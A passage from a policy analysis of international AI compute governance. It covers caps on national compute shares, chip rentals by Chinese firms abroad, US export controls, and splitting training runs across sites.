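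Once sites are shared, the parties again have to consider the balance between countries. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* recommended that the authority's charter set principles for locating plants and stockpiles, so that no nation need fear the advantage another gained by hosting them. The same concern would apply to chips. If one shared site held 10 million H100-equivalents, its host could seize all of them. With four equal sites in different countries, each host could seize 2.5 million, and with ten, 1 million. Limiting the size of each site would then work much like a territorial ceiling, at least for the shared chips, and the parties would have to negotiate which countries got a site.

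## The case for spreading compute across many countries

Dividing shared sites among several host countries limits what any one of them can seize. Advocates of dispersal would apply the same idea to compute in general, with data centres in enough countries that nobody depends entirely on one host.

Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, argue that a state can enforce its rules most easily on computers in its own territory. It could, for example, require an audit before anyone trains a model there. A country without data centres cannot do this, and its banks and hospitals rely on models that companies train and run under other countries' laws. Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* adds that if a country has no capacity to fall back on, others can disregard its rules when those rules matter most. It recommends a deliberately small amount of material control,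 above all pooled compute, so that countries can reverse their dependence if necessary.

Large countries can also end up dependent. Brookings compares data centres with chip manufacturing, which is so concentrated in Taiwan that other countries have a strategic interest in the island's safety. Brookings doubts that data centres will ever be that concentrated. But if many training clusters ended up in one region abroad, the United States might have to make new security commitments to defend them.

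The last argument is that spreading compute lowers the chance of losing most of it at once. Suppose each site has a 10% chance of going out of action in a given year. If all the chips are at one site, the chance of losing everything is 10%. With ten equal sites whose risks are independent, the chance of losing half or more of the capacity is about 0.2%. The average loss is still a tenth of capacity, and the chance of losing at least one site rises to 65%. Dispersal therefore makes large losses rarer but small ones more common, which suits anyone who mainly needs some service to continue.

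### A census of cloud regions

Lehdonvirta and colleagues at Oxford and the Australian National University made an early attempt to map AI compute. In October 2023 they went through the websites and customer interfaces of six large cloud providers: Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. They counted *cloud regions*, which are clusters of linked data centres that a customer can choose to rent from, and noted which of five Nvidia chips each region offered. They also interviewed ten experts, including three from cloud companies.

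The providers had 187 regions in 39 countries, and 101 of these regions, in 30 countries, offered at least one of the chips. China had 27 of those 101 regions and the United States had 22, which together was almost as many as the rest of the world had. The American regions had better chips. Eight of the nine regions with H100s were in the United States, and the other was in the Netherlands.

Lehdonvirta and colleagues sorted countries by the best chip on offer:

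- The United States, China and 15 others had A100s or H100s, which suit training. The paper calls the 15 the "Compute North".
- Another 13, the "Compute South", had only the older V100, which is better suited to running finished models. They included Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa.
- All remaining countries formed the "Compute Desert", with none of these chips in the six providers' regions. Most poor countries were in this group, but so were Norway and the United Arab Emirates.

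The experts suggested that training chips had gathered in so few places because developers can train models from a distance, so providers have little reason to copy their biggest clusters everywhere. They thought weaker chips were spread more widely because finished models need to run near users. If this is right, an agreement could disperse inference fairly easily but would have to work against the market to disperse training.

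The census shows where customers could rent certain chips, but not how many there were. The providers treated the number in each region as highly confidential, though the experts generally expected American regions to have more of any given type. The census also left out private clusters and Google's own chips. It placed Finland in the Compute Desert even though the country hosts LUMI, a public supercomputer with 11,912 AMD chips, and Taiwan in the Compute South even though TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips there.

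ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports a later count of 225 regions, 132 of which had AI chips. Those 132 were in 33 countries, 24 of which could train models. That is up from 17 in the earlier count, although part of the increase may come from a broader definition of AI chips.

### Where the chips are now

Estimates of capacity show much more concentration than counts of regions do. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported in October 2026 that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, which leaves about 18% for all other countries. The American share is still growing, and was 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the same research. China had about 18% of the world's AI chips, but they were less powerful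 on average.

Australia, Italy and South Korea all counted as Compute North in 2023, but *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) found no major AI cluster publicly known to be operating in any of them. Europe's publicly reported large AI data centres appear to have less computing power combined than one Amazon campus in Indiana. A country can therefore count as a training country and still have almost none of the world's training capacity.

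The record for power capacity at a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that just over 60 very large sites, some unfinished, have capacity equal to about 27% of the world's deployed AI compute, and that only three of these sites are in China.

China's share is the least certain of these figures. An analysis by the Federal Reserve (2026) treats data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound, because coverage is limited and China discloses little. Even if China had twice as much compute as Epoch AI estimates and all other figures were right, the American share would fall to about 65%.

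### A maximum share of 40%

The simplest rule for spreading compute is a cap on any one country's share. Suppose the cap is 40% of the world's AI compute and the world has 20 million H100-equivalents, a little more than the 17.1 million in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The present stock is probably larger, since Liang's figures imply about 44 million, but the shares would work the same way.

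| Host | Present share | Present capacity | Limit at 40% | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 14.4 million | 8 million | 6.4 million over |
| China | 10% | 2 million | 8 million | Could quadruple |
| All other countries together | 18% | 3.6 million | 8 million each | Nobody near the limit |

In practice, a 40% ceiling would limit the United States and probably no other country for years. Europe 2031 projects that in 2031 China will have 15% of capacity, all of Europe about 5%, and the remaining countries outside the United States 11% combined. Even if one country hosted everything outside the United States and China, it could more than double its capacity before reaching the ceiling.

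It would also allow a lot of concentration, since two countries could together host 80% of the world's compute and three could host all of it. A ceiling of 10% would require at least ten hosts, but the United States would have to give up 12.4 million of its 14.4 million, and China would already be at its limit.

How the United States met a 40% ceiling would make a big difference. If it moved 6.4 million H100-equivalents abroad, the rest of the world would have to find room for more than it hosts today. If it shut chips down instead, the world total would shrink too, and so would the number that 40% represents. Other countries host 5.6 million, so the United States could keep only *x* million, where:

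*x* ÷ (*x* + 5.6) = 0.4, so *x* ≈ 3.7

The United States would have to shut down 10.7 million H100-equivalents, almost three-quarters of its stock. Other countries could also tighten the limit by closing their own data centres. Drafters could avoid this by setting the 40% limit as a share of a fixed total.

The United States could lower its share of the world's compute without giving up existing chips if most new chips went to other countries. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that pace, the US share would fall to 40% in about six months if every new chip went elsewhere, or in a little over a year if the United States took 30% of them. Neither would be easy, because the rest of the world has been getting only 22% of new compute and would have to build sites and power supplies much faster.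 If a treaty froze the world's total, the United States could reach 40% only by moving or scrapping chips. A government that wanted both to spread compute and to cap the total might therefore prefer to spread it first.

### Minimums and rights of access

A maximum share does not determine which countries get the capacity that leaves the United States. Much of it would probably go to rich countries with spare electricity, and most of the Compute Desert would still have none.

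An agreement could instead guarantee each country a minimum amount of compute. By the later count of cloud regions, about 160 members of the United Nations have no public cloud region with AI chips. Guaranteeing each of them 20,000 H100-equivalents would take 3.2 million, or 16% of the 20 million. That is half of what the United States would have to give up under the 40% rule.

If the guarantee only gave countries permission to install chips, it would do little for a country that couldn't afford them. At 2025 prices, 20,000 H100s would cost roughly $600 million and need about 30 megawatts of power. If the agreement promised the chips themselves, someone would have to pay for them and for the engineers who run them. A small country might reasonably prefer cheaper access to a larger site in a neighbouring country.

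A third kind of rule would give countries without data centres a right to use capacity elsewhere. Hosts could set aside 5% of their compute for them. Out of 20 million H100-equivalents, this would be 1 million, or about 6,000 for each of the 160 countries. Sharing capacity this way would be much cheaper than building 160 sites, and the chips would not have to move.

A host can still refuse to honour the right, and would be most tempted to do so in the kind of dispute the right is meant for. A country could reduce this risk by holding its entitlement in several places. If it had 1,500 H100-equivalents in each of four countries and one refused access, it would lose a quarter of that capacity. The pooled compute that the Portulans Institute recommends could also reduce the risk, if members spread the pool across more than one country.

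Some governments already bring compute into their own territory without any treaty. Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying* describes four tiers in the European Union's Cloud and AI Development Act, whose requirements for European ownership and location vary with how sensitive the infrastructure is. If many governments adopted such rules, compute would become more dispersed. But the rules help only places that are rich enough to build, or large enough that cloud companies will build there to keep their customers.

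### The strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres

Iran's drone strikes on three Amazon facilities in the Middle East on 1 March 2026 illustrate the argument about survival. Iran launched them in response to the US military campaign Operation Epic Fury. According to Brookings, Amazon confirmed structural damage and interrupted power. Water from the fire suppression systems caused further damage.

Brookings gives no estimate of what Amazon's customers lost. Their losses would have depended largely on whether they kept copies of their data elsewhere and could get enough capacity there to keep operating.

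Supporters of dispersal can fairly say that a country with all its compute in the Gulf would have been in serious trouble. But the risks to the three facilities were not independent, since one attacker hit them all on the same day. Ten sites in ten neighbouring countries may offer little more protection than ten sites in one country if all the sites are within range of the same drones. A dispersal rule meant to protect against war would need a limit for each region as well as for each country.

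Iran's state media said that the Revolutionary Guards had targeted the data centre in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence operations. If so, a small country that filled its guaranteed minimum with American tenants might become a target for those tenants' enemies.

Hosts can protect sites with reinforced buildings, jamming equipment and air defences. Brookings warns that these are costly and may not stop a sustained swarm of cheap drones or an attack on the off-site power supply, and that no agreement with a host state can guarantee a site's physical safety. In April, Epoch AI thought that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data centre building and disrupt Gulf investment in AI, though it probably wouldn't derail the worldwide buildout.

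For Brookings, the policy question is which workloads can go in which countries, and on what conditions. A company might run finished models in the Gulf for local users but train its most valuable models at home. An attack in the Gulf would then interrupt a service without destroying the only cluster that could train the next model.

### Inspectors, smugglers and costs

Critics object that dispersal gives inspectors more work, which is true if it increases the number of buildings, but it need not. Twenty million H100-equivalents would fill 200 campuses of 100,000 each, whether in 5 countries or 50. With 50 hosts, inspectors would have to deal with ten times as many governments, each with its own entry rules and customs service. But an uncooperative host could hide less, because with equal shares each country would hold 2% of the world's compute, compared with 20% if there were only five hosts.

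Smuggling is a more serious worry, because chips that pass through more countries are easier to divert. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000, or roughly a third of China's total compute. Malaysia seems to have been an important route. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China (Juniewicz, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*).

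Malaysia does try to stop this trade. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that officials caught a consignment falsely declared as electric components, in transit between two Asian countries. But the shipment was worth less than half a percent of the gap that Juniewicz found. In December a Malaysian minister said authorities were struggling to enforce new rules because they lacked proper records of chip customers, according to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026).

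An agreement could require a country to have a working register of chips and customers before it received a larger allowance, though this would delay the spread of compute to the countries that have the least. Spreading compute might also weaken the motive for smuggling. Under the 40% rule, China could legally quadruple its capacity, so it would have less reason to pay smugglers if suppliers were willing to sell to it. This effect would be weaker under a tight overall cap, since a country at its limit would still want more.

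Dispersal would also cost more. Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of data centres and found that differences in land and labour costs matter little, because servers make up most of the capital cost and sell for similar prices everywhere. Delays matter much more. Opening a 100-megawatt US data centre a year late would cost over $500 million across its lifetime, more than 5% of its value. Even doubling its electricity price would cost less.

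This gives a rough price for the 40% rule. At the power needs of an H100, the 6.4 million chips that would have to leave the United States need about 9,600 megawatts, or 96 sites of 100 megawatts each. A year's delay at every site would cost about $48 billion in total, which is about 7% of what America's largest technology companies will spend on compute clusters in 2026. The cost could be much lower in countries with short delays and higher in those with long ones. The model ranks the United States and the United Arab Emirates highest and Germany, which has the longest delays, last. Moving chips to Finland, Canada or India might therefore be fairly affordable, but a rule that gave every country the same minimum would send chips to many places where companies would wait years for a grid connection.

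Critics also point out that moving chips abroad doesn't necessarily change who owns or runs them. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. ORF Middle East notes that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have committed to enormous projects but still depend on American chips and on the companies that operate the sites.

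Liu and Turobov (2026) warn in *AI supply chain country report* that neither hosting an activity nor being home to the company behind it is enough to establish government control. Companies based in Switzerland hold nine recorded positions in the AI supply chain, only one of which is in Switzerland, while Vietnamese companies hold one and Vietnam hosts four. A host country can still inspect a building or cut its power, which a country in the Compute Desert can't do. But advocates who want countries to be able to run AI services by themselves need rules on ownership and training for local engineers as well as a rule on location.

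### Many countries, few sites

Dispersal and consolidation sound like opposites, but they can concern different quantities. An agreement can reduce the number of buildings that house AI chips and still increase the number of countries that have one. Here are three ways to arrange the same 20 million H100-equivalents:

| Arrangement | Sites | Host countries | Held by each host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large sites in two countries | 100 | 2 | 10 million |
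| Five large sites in each of 20 countries | 100 | 20 | 1 million |
| Clusters of 1,000 in 100 countries | 20,000 | 100 | 200,000 |

The first two arrangements give inspectors the same number of buildings to watch. The second also prevents any single host from seizing more than 5% of the world's compute, so it serves both aims reasonably well. In the third, each host could seize even less, but inspectors would have to visit 20,000 sites. Every cluster would far exceed 16 H100-equivalents, the threshold above which the MIRI draft requires a declared, monitored site.

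Guaranteed minimums would be harder to accommodate. Adding one site for each of the 160 countries without AI chips would bring the second arrangement to 260 sites, still far fewer than the nuclear facilities that international inspectors monitor. But on the MIRI draft's assumptions, a site with 20,000 H100-equivalents could reach the training limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 14 hours. Each new site would therefore need continuous monitoring, even though all 160 together would hold only 3.2 million H100-equivalents. Raising the training limit, or giving these countries access rights at the existing 100 sites, would avoid most of that monitoring.

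The MIRI draft would concentrate chips in a few known places, partly so that other states can disable them if a country breaks the agreement. Advocates of dispersal want compute to survive that kind of attack. These aims conflict because a data centre that can withstand drones would protect a forbidden training run as well as a hospital's records.

Dispersal across 20 countries would not prevent such a run. On the same assumptions, a host that seized its 1 million H100-equivalents could perform 10²⁶ operations in just over a day. But other countries would hold 19 million, compared with only 10 million in the two-host arrangement. The advantage of dispersal depends on which countries are hosts. If the United States and 12 close allies were among the 20, and the allies sided with it, it could draw on 13 million, only slightly less than the 14.4 million it would have at its present share.

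## Whether renting from abroad separates control from location

Counting the chips each host could seize makes sense for a crisis. In ordinary times, though, a customer abroad may be using those chips, and the host may not know who the customer is. If a company in Shanghai can train a model in Jakarta as easily as at home, whether location still matters depends on what control means, because several parties can each control part of what happens in one data centre.

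### Who can do what

Control over a rented cluster consists of a few abilities, such as stopping the work or keeping its results. This is roughly how they divide when a different party fills each of the five roles, though contracts can change the details.

| | Host country | Operator | Chip owner | Renter | Supplier's government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start work | No | Only by making machines available | Only through the lease | Yes | No |
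| Stop work | Yes, by cutting the power | Yes, by cutting the connection | By ending the lease | Its own work only | Slowly, by refusing licences |
| See the work | Power use, and any records it demands | Network traffic and hardware use | What the operator reports | Everything | Reports and intelligence |
| Choose who may use the chips | By law | Yes | Through the lease | Only if it may sublet | By licence conditions |
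| Keep the results | Only copies left on site | Only copies left on site | No | Yes | No |
| Take the hardware | Yes, by force | Has it, but can't lawfully keep it | Yes, if the host lets it leave | No | No, but it can restrict resale |

The renter can easily take the result home because it is small. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, fills 2 terabytes. Over a 10-gigabit connection it could leave the country in less than half an hour:

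2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 1,600 seconds ≈ 27 minutes

The renter needs a working connection to do any of this, and the operator can cut that connection within minutes. This is true even of *bare-metal* rental, in which the customer gets whole servers without the software that usually divides them among several customers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) notes that a bare-metal provider still controls its own network.

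It is harder to see what a renter is computing than to stop it. An operator can measure how hard the chips are running and how much data goes in and out, but a renter can hide most of the content by encrypting its traffic. The host government sees even less unless it demands records. Both the United States and China have laws that compel their companies to hand over data wherever it is stored, so the operator's home government may be able to learn more about a campus than the host government can.

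The supplier's government may also know little about these rentals. In August 2026, a US agency was still mapping how Chinese companies rent chips overseas, according to Stanciuc (2026), *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*. The Chinese model Kimi K3 had drawn attention to the practice.

### Three sets of rentals

INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health, is a small renter, but its case includes all five roles. The Wall Street Journal reported on the deal in November 2025, and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* describes it. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a server maker in the United States. Aivres sold 32 racks of 72 chips each, 2,304 in all, to the Indonesian telecommunications company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for about $100 million. Aivres had found INF Tech as a customer before Indosat committed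 to the purchase. By October 2025 the servers were in Jakarta.

Lawyers considered the arrangement legal. INF Tech said it did no military research and complied with US export controls. Representatives of Fudan University, where INF Tech's founder heads the AI institute, reportedly took part in the negotiations, but only INF Tech signed the contract. A host that checked only the name on the contract might therefore have missed another possible user.

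The cluster is equivalent to about 5,000 H100s, if each chip counts as a B200. That is about seven times the amount that now requires a US licence when the customer is Chinese.

Tencent's deal is larger, but its exact size is less clear. Tan describes it as a $1.2 billion agreement from December 2025 for access to 15,000 B200 chips through a Japanese cloud provider. But the Financial Times, as quoted by Wccftech, reported that the provider, Datasection, had contracts worth more than $1.2 billion for "a significant portion" of its 15,000 chips. Tencent's share is therefore at most the whole stock of 34,000 H100-equivalents.

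The customer also dealt with Datasection through a third party. According to Asianet Newsable, citing a report in Barron's, the chips were for data centres in Japan and Australia. When asked about Tencent, Datasection's chief executive answered, "I don't say yes; I don't say no." A territorial ceiling would have counted the chips towards the limits for Japan and Australia without anyone having to find out who was using them.

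There is no comparable count for ByteDance and Alibaba. Tan reported in May 2026 that both had used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres to train their latest large language models, but he doesn't say how many chips. Garcia Herrero writes in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (2026) that Chinese firms dominate the region's rental market. Tan also counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that tried to access restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries.

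Estimates of China's total rented capacity abroad are much larger than the capacity in cases with published numbers. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report that cites the South China Morning Post, puts the total at 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and a projected 2.8 million by the end of 2027. INF Tech and Tencent together account for at most 4% of the 2026 figure. Most of the information about renting that an agreement would require is not public.

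### What changed after November 2026

Those projections came before the United States extended its chip restrictions to overseas data centres with Chinese customers. The change soon affected Chinese AI developers. AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters report from 2 December, says that Z.AI had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, warned that major releases might take more than a year instead of six months.

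Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.4 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027. It is now considering moving up to half of its budget for renting and buying those chips to Chinese suppliers. Alibaba and ByteDance are also moving some of their spending. None of the three has settled on an amount, because they don't know how strictly Washington will enforce the rule. Chinese chipmakers also can't meet the demand. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that everyone in China would have less advanced compute to work with, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026).

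Lenders reacted too. Faisal (2026) relays a Bloomberg report in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* that four loans worth $7.8 billion faced delays, extra reviews or a shortage of lenders, though nobody had reported a cancelled deal. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) write in *No Red Flags* that operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips. The paper also cites a Korean report that Nvidia had told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries.

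None of these reports mentions a host government cutting power or sending in the police. Chinese companies were losing access to chips in Malaysia and Indonesia partly because of a US government decision, but mostly because suppliers, operators and banks feared further US action. This is evidence against renters having full control, but it doesn't show that host governments have it. A supplier's government can't shut off the computers directly, but it can make serving a particular customer too risky for a company that needs loans and future chip supplies.

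It is hard to say how much of the disruption comes from the limits on renting, because the same rule also added licence requirements for five countries and made it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. Nvidia also stopped shipping the H200, which it had been allowed to sell to some Chinese customers.

The pressure on existing rentals also takes time to have an effect, because operators have 90 days to get a licence. That is just long enough for Datasection's 15,000 chips to finish a run of 10²⁶ operations, if Tencent could use them all.

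### Rhodium's two scenarios

*Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group on 2 December 2026, estimates how tighter controls might change the balance of compute between the United States and China. It compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent. In its first scenario, Chinese companies can still rent American chips, but only through the large US cloud companies. In the second, the United States strictly enforces its controls on remote access, stops smuggling and withdraws the licences for H200 sales to China.

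| US compute as a multiple of China's | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production stays weak | 2030, if it grows well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting through US cloud companies | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict controls | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Rhodium says that strict controls would double the 2027 ratio from 6 to 12. If American capacity stayed the same, this would halve what Chinese companies could use, but the limits on renting would not account for all of the loss. ABC News cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that overseas rentals could make up about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027. Taking away a third would raise the ratio from 6 to 9:

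6 ÷ (1 − ⅓) = 9

The rest of the rise, from 9 to 12, would then come from ending smuggling and H200 sales. This split is rough, because the two organisations may count compute differently, but it suggests that remote access is the largest of the three, though not the only one that matters.

By 2030 China's own chip production matters more than the rules on renting. Under strict controls, the ratio is 17 if Chinese production stays weak and 5 if it succeeds. The ratio is also 5 if renting continues and Chinese production stays weak. If strict controls caused China to build a successful chip industry, the United States could therefore end up no further ahead in 2030 than if it had let Chinese companies rent. Tencent's plan to move up to half of its Nvidia budget to Chinese chips is a small step toward such an industry, though the money won't produce more chips if the factories are already full.

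Rhodium's ratio also counts the two countries differently. The American figure covers chips installed in the United States, whoever uses them, while the Chinese figure covers capacity that Chinese companies can use, wherever it is. Chips in Texas rented by a Chinese company would count on both sides. The first scenario could produce many such cases, depending on where the American cloud companies put the capacity. Treaty negotiators would have to choose one method for both countries, which could change the ratio considerably.

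### Territory, provider and chip

The study that found AI chips in 33 countries, by researchers at the University of Oxford and Aalto University, also comes closer to separating the roles. According to its abstract, which a Chinese site reposted under the title *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), the study examines how much AI compute a country has on its territory, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies supply the chips. It covers nine public cloud providers with about 70% of the global market. Three are American, three Chinese and three European, according to ITPro.

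Of the 132 cloud regions with AI chips in the study, 26 were in the United States, 22 in China and 27 in the European Union. The remaining 57 were elsewhere, but Brazil had the only ones in South America and South Africa the only ones in Africa. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries had regions run by a domestic company. Most of the chips came from Nvidia, so few countries could claim independence from foreign chip suppliers.

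The second result partly reflects the choice of providers. All nine companies came from the United States, China or Europe, so no country elsewhere could have qualified. The researchers acknowledge that smaller local providers may add meaningful capacity in their home markets. Like the 2023 census, the count leaves out how many chips each region has.

The Jakarta cluster is on Indonesian territory (the first level), belongs to an Indonesian provider (the second) and uses American chips (the third). Indonesia does quite well by this standard, although a company in Shanghai uses the cluster. The study is about infrastructure, so leaving out the customer is reasonable, but an arms agreement would need the renter as a fourth level. The events of November 2026 suggest that the third level can matter more than the first two, since Indonesian territory and ownership would do little to protect the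 contract if Washington refused a licence.

Several American companies now sell "sovereign" services that promise governments more control over computing on their soil. An issue brief from Stanford HAI finds that offers from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI can increase domestic control, but often rearrange a country's dependence on foreign suppliers. For instance, a government might gain the power to decide who uses a data centre but still depend on the same company for new chips.

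### What a host can stop, and when

The location of rented chips matters little for the results of training, but it still largely matters for anything that needs the chips. A renter using 100,000 H100-equivalents at 40% of peak speed would take about 29 days to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Developers regularly save a *checkpoint*, a copy of the partly trained model from which they can resume. If the host cuts the power on day 20 and the renter has kept its checkpoints abroad, the renter loses only the work since the last one. It can finish the run in another nine days if it finds a similar campus. If the host finds out about the run on day 30, cutting the power will prevent the next run but won't affect the finished model.

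The operator controls the network, so it could in principle stop a renter from copying a model out. It would have to restrict large transfers from the first day, because a renter that copies every checkpoint home will have most of the model before anyone becomes suspicious. Few commercial customers would accept this unless every provider imposed the same restriction.

Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that the infrastructure behind America's lead in chips and cloud services also helps Chinese models spread. Once a developer publishes a model, nobody can recall it. Other companies can run it on their own chips, so cutting off the developer's access to computing would not remove the model from their servers.

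A host has much more leverage over a company that runs a model for users, which takes chips all the time, than over one that needs chips for a month. If a company serves millions of customers from a rented campus and the host disconnects it, the service there stops at once. The company still has the model but must find somewhere else to run it, which could be slow if most large campuses are already full.

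Some military uses are also difficult to separate from location. Tan notes that cloud access is enough for training frontier models and for intelligence analysis, but that autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions require physical access to chips. A government that expected a war would have good reason to keep the chips for those uses at home, even if it rented other computing capacity abroad.

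A host country gains more by seizing the hardware than by disconnecting a customer, but seizure is often unnecessary and may hurt the wrong party. If Indonesia wanted to stop INF Tech, it could order Indosat to end the service. Seizing the servers would cost an Indonesian company its $100 million investment, while INF Tech would keep any models it had already copied. In Tencent's case, Australia would be seizing a Japanese company's property to pressure a Chinese one.

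A host country that seized a campus could also lose access to spare parts and new chips from the United States. That would be a serious penalty for a country planning a commercial AI industry, but a minor one for a government that needed the chips for only a few weeks.

Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The US government would then have jurisdiction over the data centre as well as the supplier, and could cut the power without waiting for a licence to expire or for another country to cooperate. It would have more control than it has over chips in Jakarta, but it would still have to discover a forbidden training run before the renter finished it.

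## Whether one training run can be split across countries

A ceiling on a country's computing capacity can limit the size of a training run only if the whole run has to be in that country. If every country had a ceiling of 1 million H100-equivalents, a developer that had to train each model in one place could use at most 1 million for a model. A developer that could link sites in four countries could use up to 4 million without any country exceeding its ceiling. Similarly, cutting the power to a campus ends a training run only if the whole run is on that campus.

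Whether this works depends mainly on how much data the sites have to exchange, and how often.

### Why chips exchange updates

A model is a long list of numbers, its *parameters*, which training adjusts in many small steps. At each step, the chips process a batch of text and calculate how to change every parameter so that the model would predict that text slightly better. The simplest way to share this work is *data parallelism*, in which each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes part of the batch. The groups then average their proposed changes, and each applies the average to its copy. Without this exchange, the developer would end up with several different models, each trained on a fraction of the data.

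Large models don't fit on one chip, so developers also divide the model. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe the usual ways to do this. In *pipeline parallelism*, each group of chips holds some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next group. In *tensor parallelism*, several chips share the calculations inside one layer and have to combine their results many times per step. Developers normally keep tensor parallelism within a single server, where chips can exchange hundreds of gigabytes a second, almost ten times as fast as over links between servers.

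Delay matters as well as *bandwidth*, the amount of data a link can carry per second. Conventional large-scale training assumes delays of a few microseconds. A signal covers only about a kilometre of fibre in that time, so chips that need such short delays have to be on the same campus. Data parallelism tolerates much longer delays, because the groups exchange updates only once per step. If a step lasts 10 seconds, a delay of 50 milliseconds over 10,000 km of fibre adds very little time. A run that spans several countries would therefore probably use data parallelism between sites and the more demanding methods within each one. *PowerScale* (2026) notes that splitting the model itself between sites requires a fast connection all the time.

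The amount of data is the harder problem. For a model with one trillion parameters and 16 bits per update, each exchange comes to:

10¹² × 16 bits = 16 terabits

The bandwidth this requires depends on how often the sites exchange updates:

16 terabits ÷ 10 seconds = 1.6 terabits per second

16 terabits ÷ 5,000 seconds = 3.2 gigabits per second

Both figures assume that the chips keep computing while the data travels. If the chips stop and wait, each exchange over a link of 1.6 terabits per second would take 10 seconds, doubling the length of the run. Keeping the wait to 5% of each step would require a link twenty times as fast, or 32 terabits per second. The usual method of combining updates can also roughly double the traffic, while compression reduces it.

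A developer can therefore either build very fast links or find a way to exchange updates less often.

### Fast links between a company's own campuses

Large AI companies have already started to link their campuses, mainly because of electricity. Five gigawatts of power is hard to find in one place, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a network of sites that work together on a single training job. The two sites in the title are about 700 miles (1,100 km) apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) says the company built a dedicated long-distance network for its AI sites.

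Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a much larger hypothetical case, in which a 4,800 km ring of fibre joins 23 data centres in the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with spare capacity. Together they would draw 10 gigawatts and train a 72-trillion-parameter model using ordinary data parallelism, with one exchange per step.

Each training step takes about 4.8 seconds. To keep the data exchange between sites below a quarter of a second per step, neighbouring sites need links of 6 petabits (6,000 terabits) per second. Delay in the fibre accounts for only about 24 milliseconds of the exchange time. Even if the chips were idle during every exchange, a 100-day run would take at most five days longer. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. At 5 × 10²⁸ operations, the run would be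 50 times the most permissive limit in the published treaty drafts.

The same network could join sites in neighbouring countries, since a border doesn't change how fibre works. Connecting sites across an ocean is harder. MAREA, a transatlantic cable, has a capacity of 200 terabits per second, according to Epoch AI. One exchange for the 72-trillion-parameter model is about 1,150 terabits, which would take almost six seconds over the whole cable, longer than the training step itself. An exchange for a one-trillion-parameter model would take less than a tenth of a second, if the developer could use the whole cable.

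This plan is theoretical, but parts of it have precedents. Epoch AI reports that Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby buildings, and that Nvidia tested a similar method on a 340-billion-parameter model at two data centres 1,000 km apart. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single large campuses where they can get the power, because linked sites have more points of failure and need more permits. A territorial ceiling would rule out the largest campuses, giving companies a strong reason to pay for the fibre to link smaller ones.

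### DiLoCo and its successors

*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023), a training method from Google DeepMind, works with much slower links. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before exchanging anything. With eight groups of chips, this produced a model as good as one trained in the ordinary way, with 500 times less communication. If a step takes 10 seconds, one exchange every 500 steps means one every 5,000 seconds, as in the slower case above.

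Each round starts with the same parameters, *θ*, at every site. Site *m* trains on its own data for perhaps 500 steps and arrives at new parameters, *θₘ*. The sites then average the differences:

Δ = average of (*θ* − *θₘ*) over all sites

A second optimisation step uses Δ to update *θ*, and every site starts the next round from the new *θ*. This step has momentum, so each update moves partly in the direction of earlier ones. Douillard and colleagues found that this gave much better models than simply averaging the parameters.

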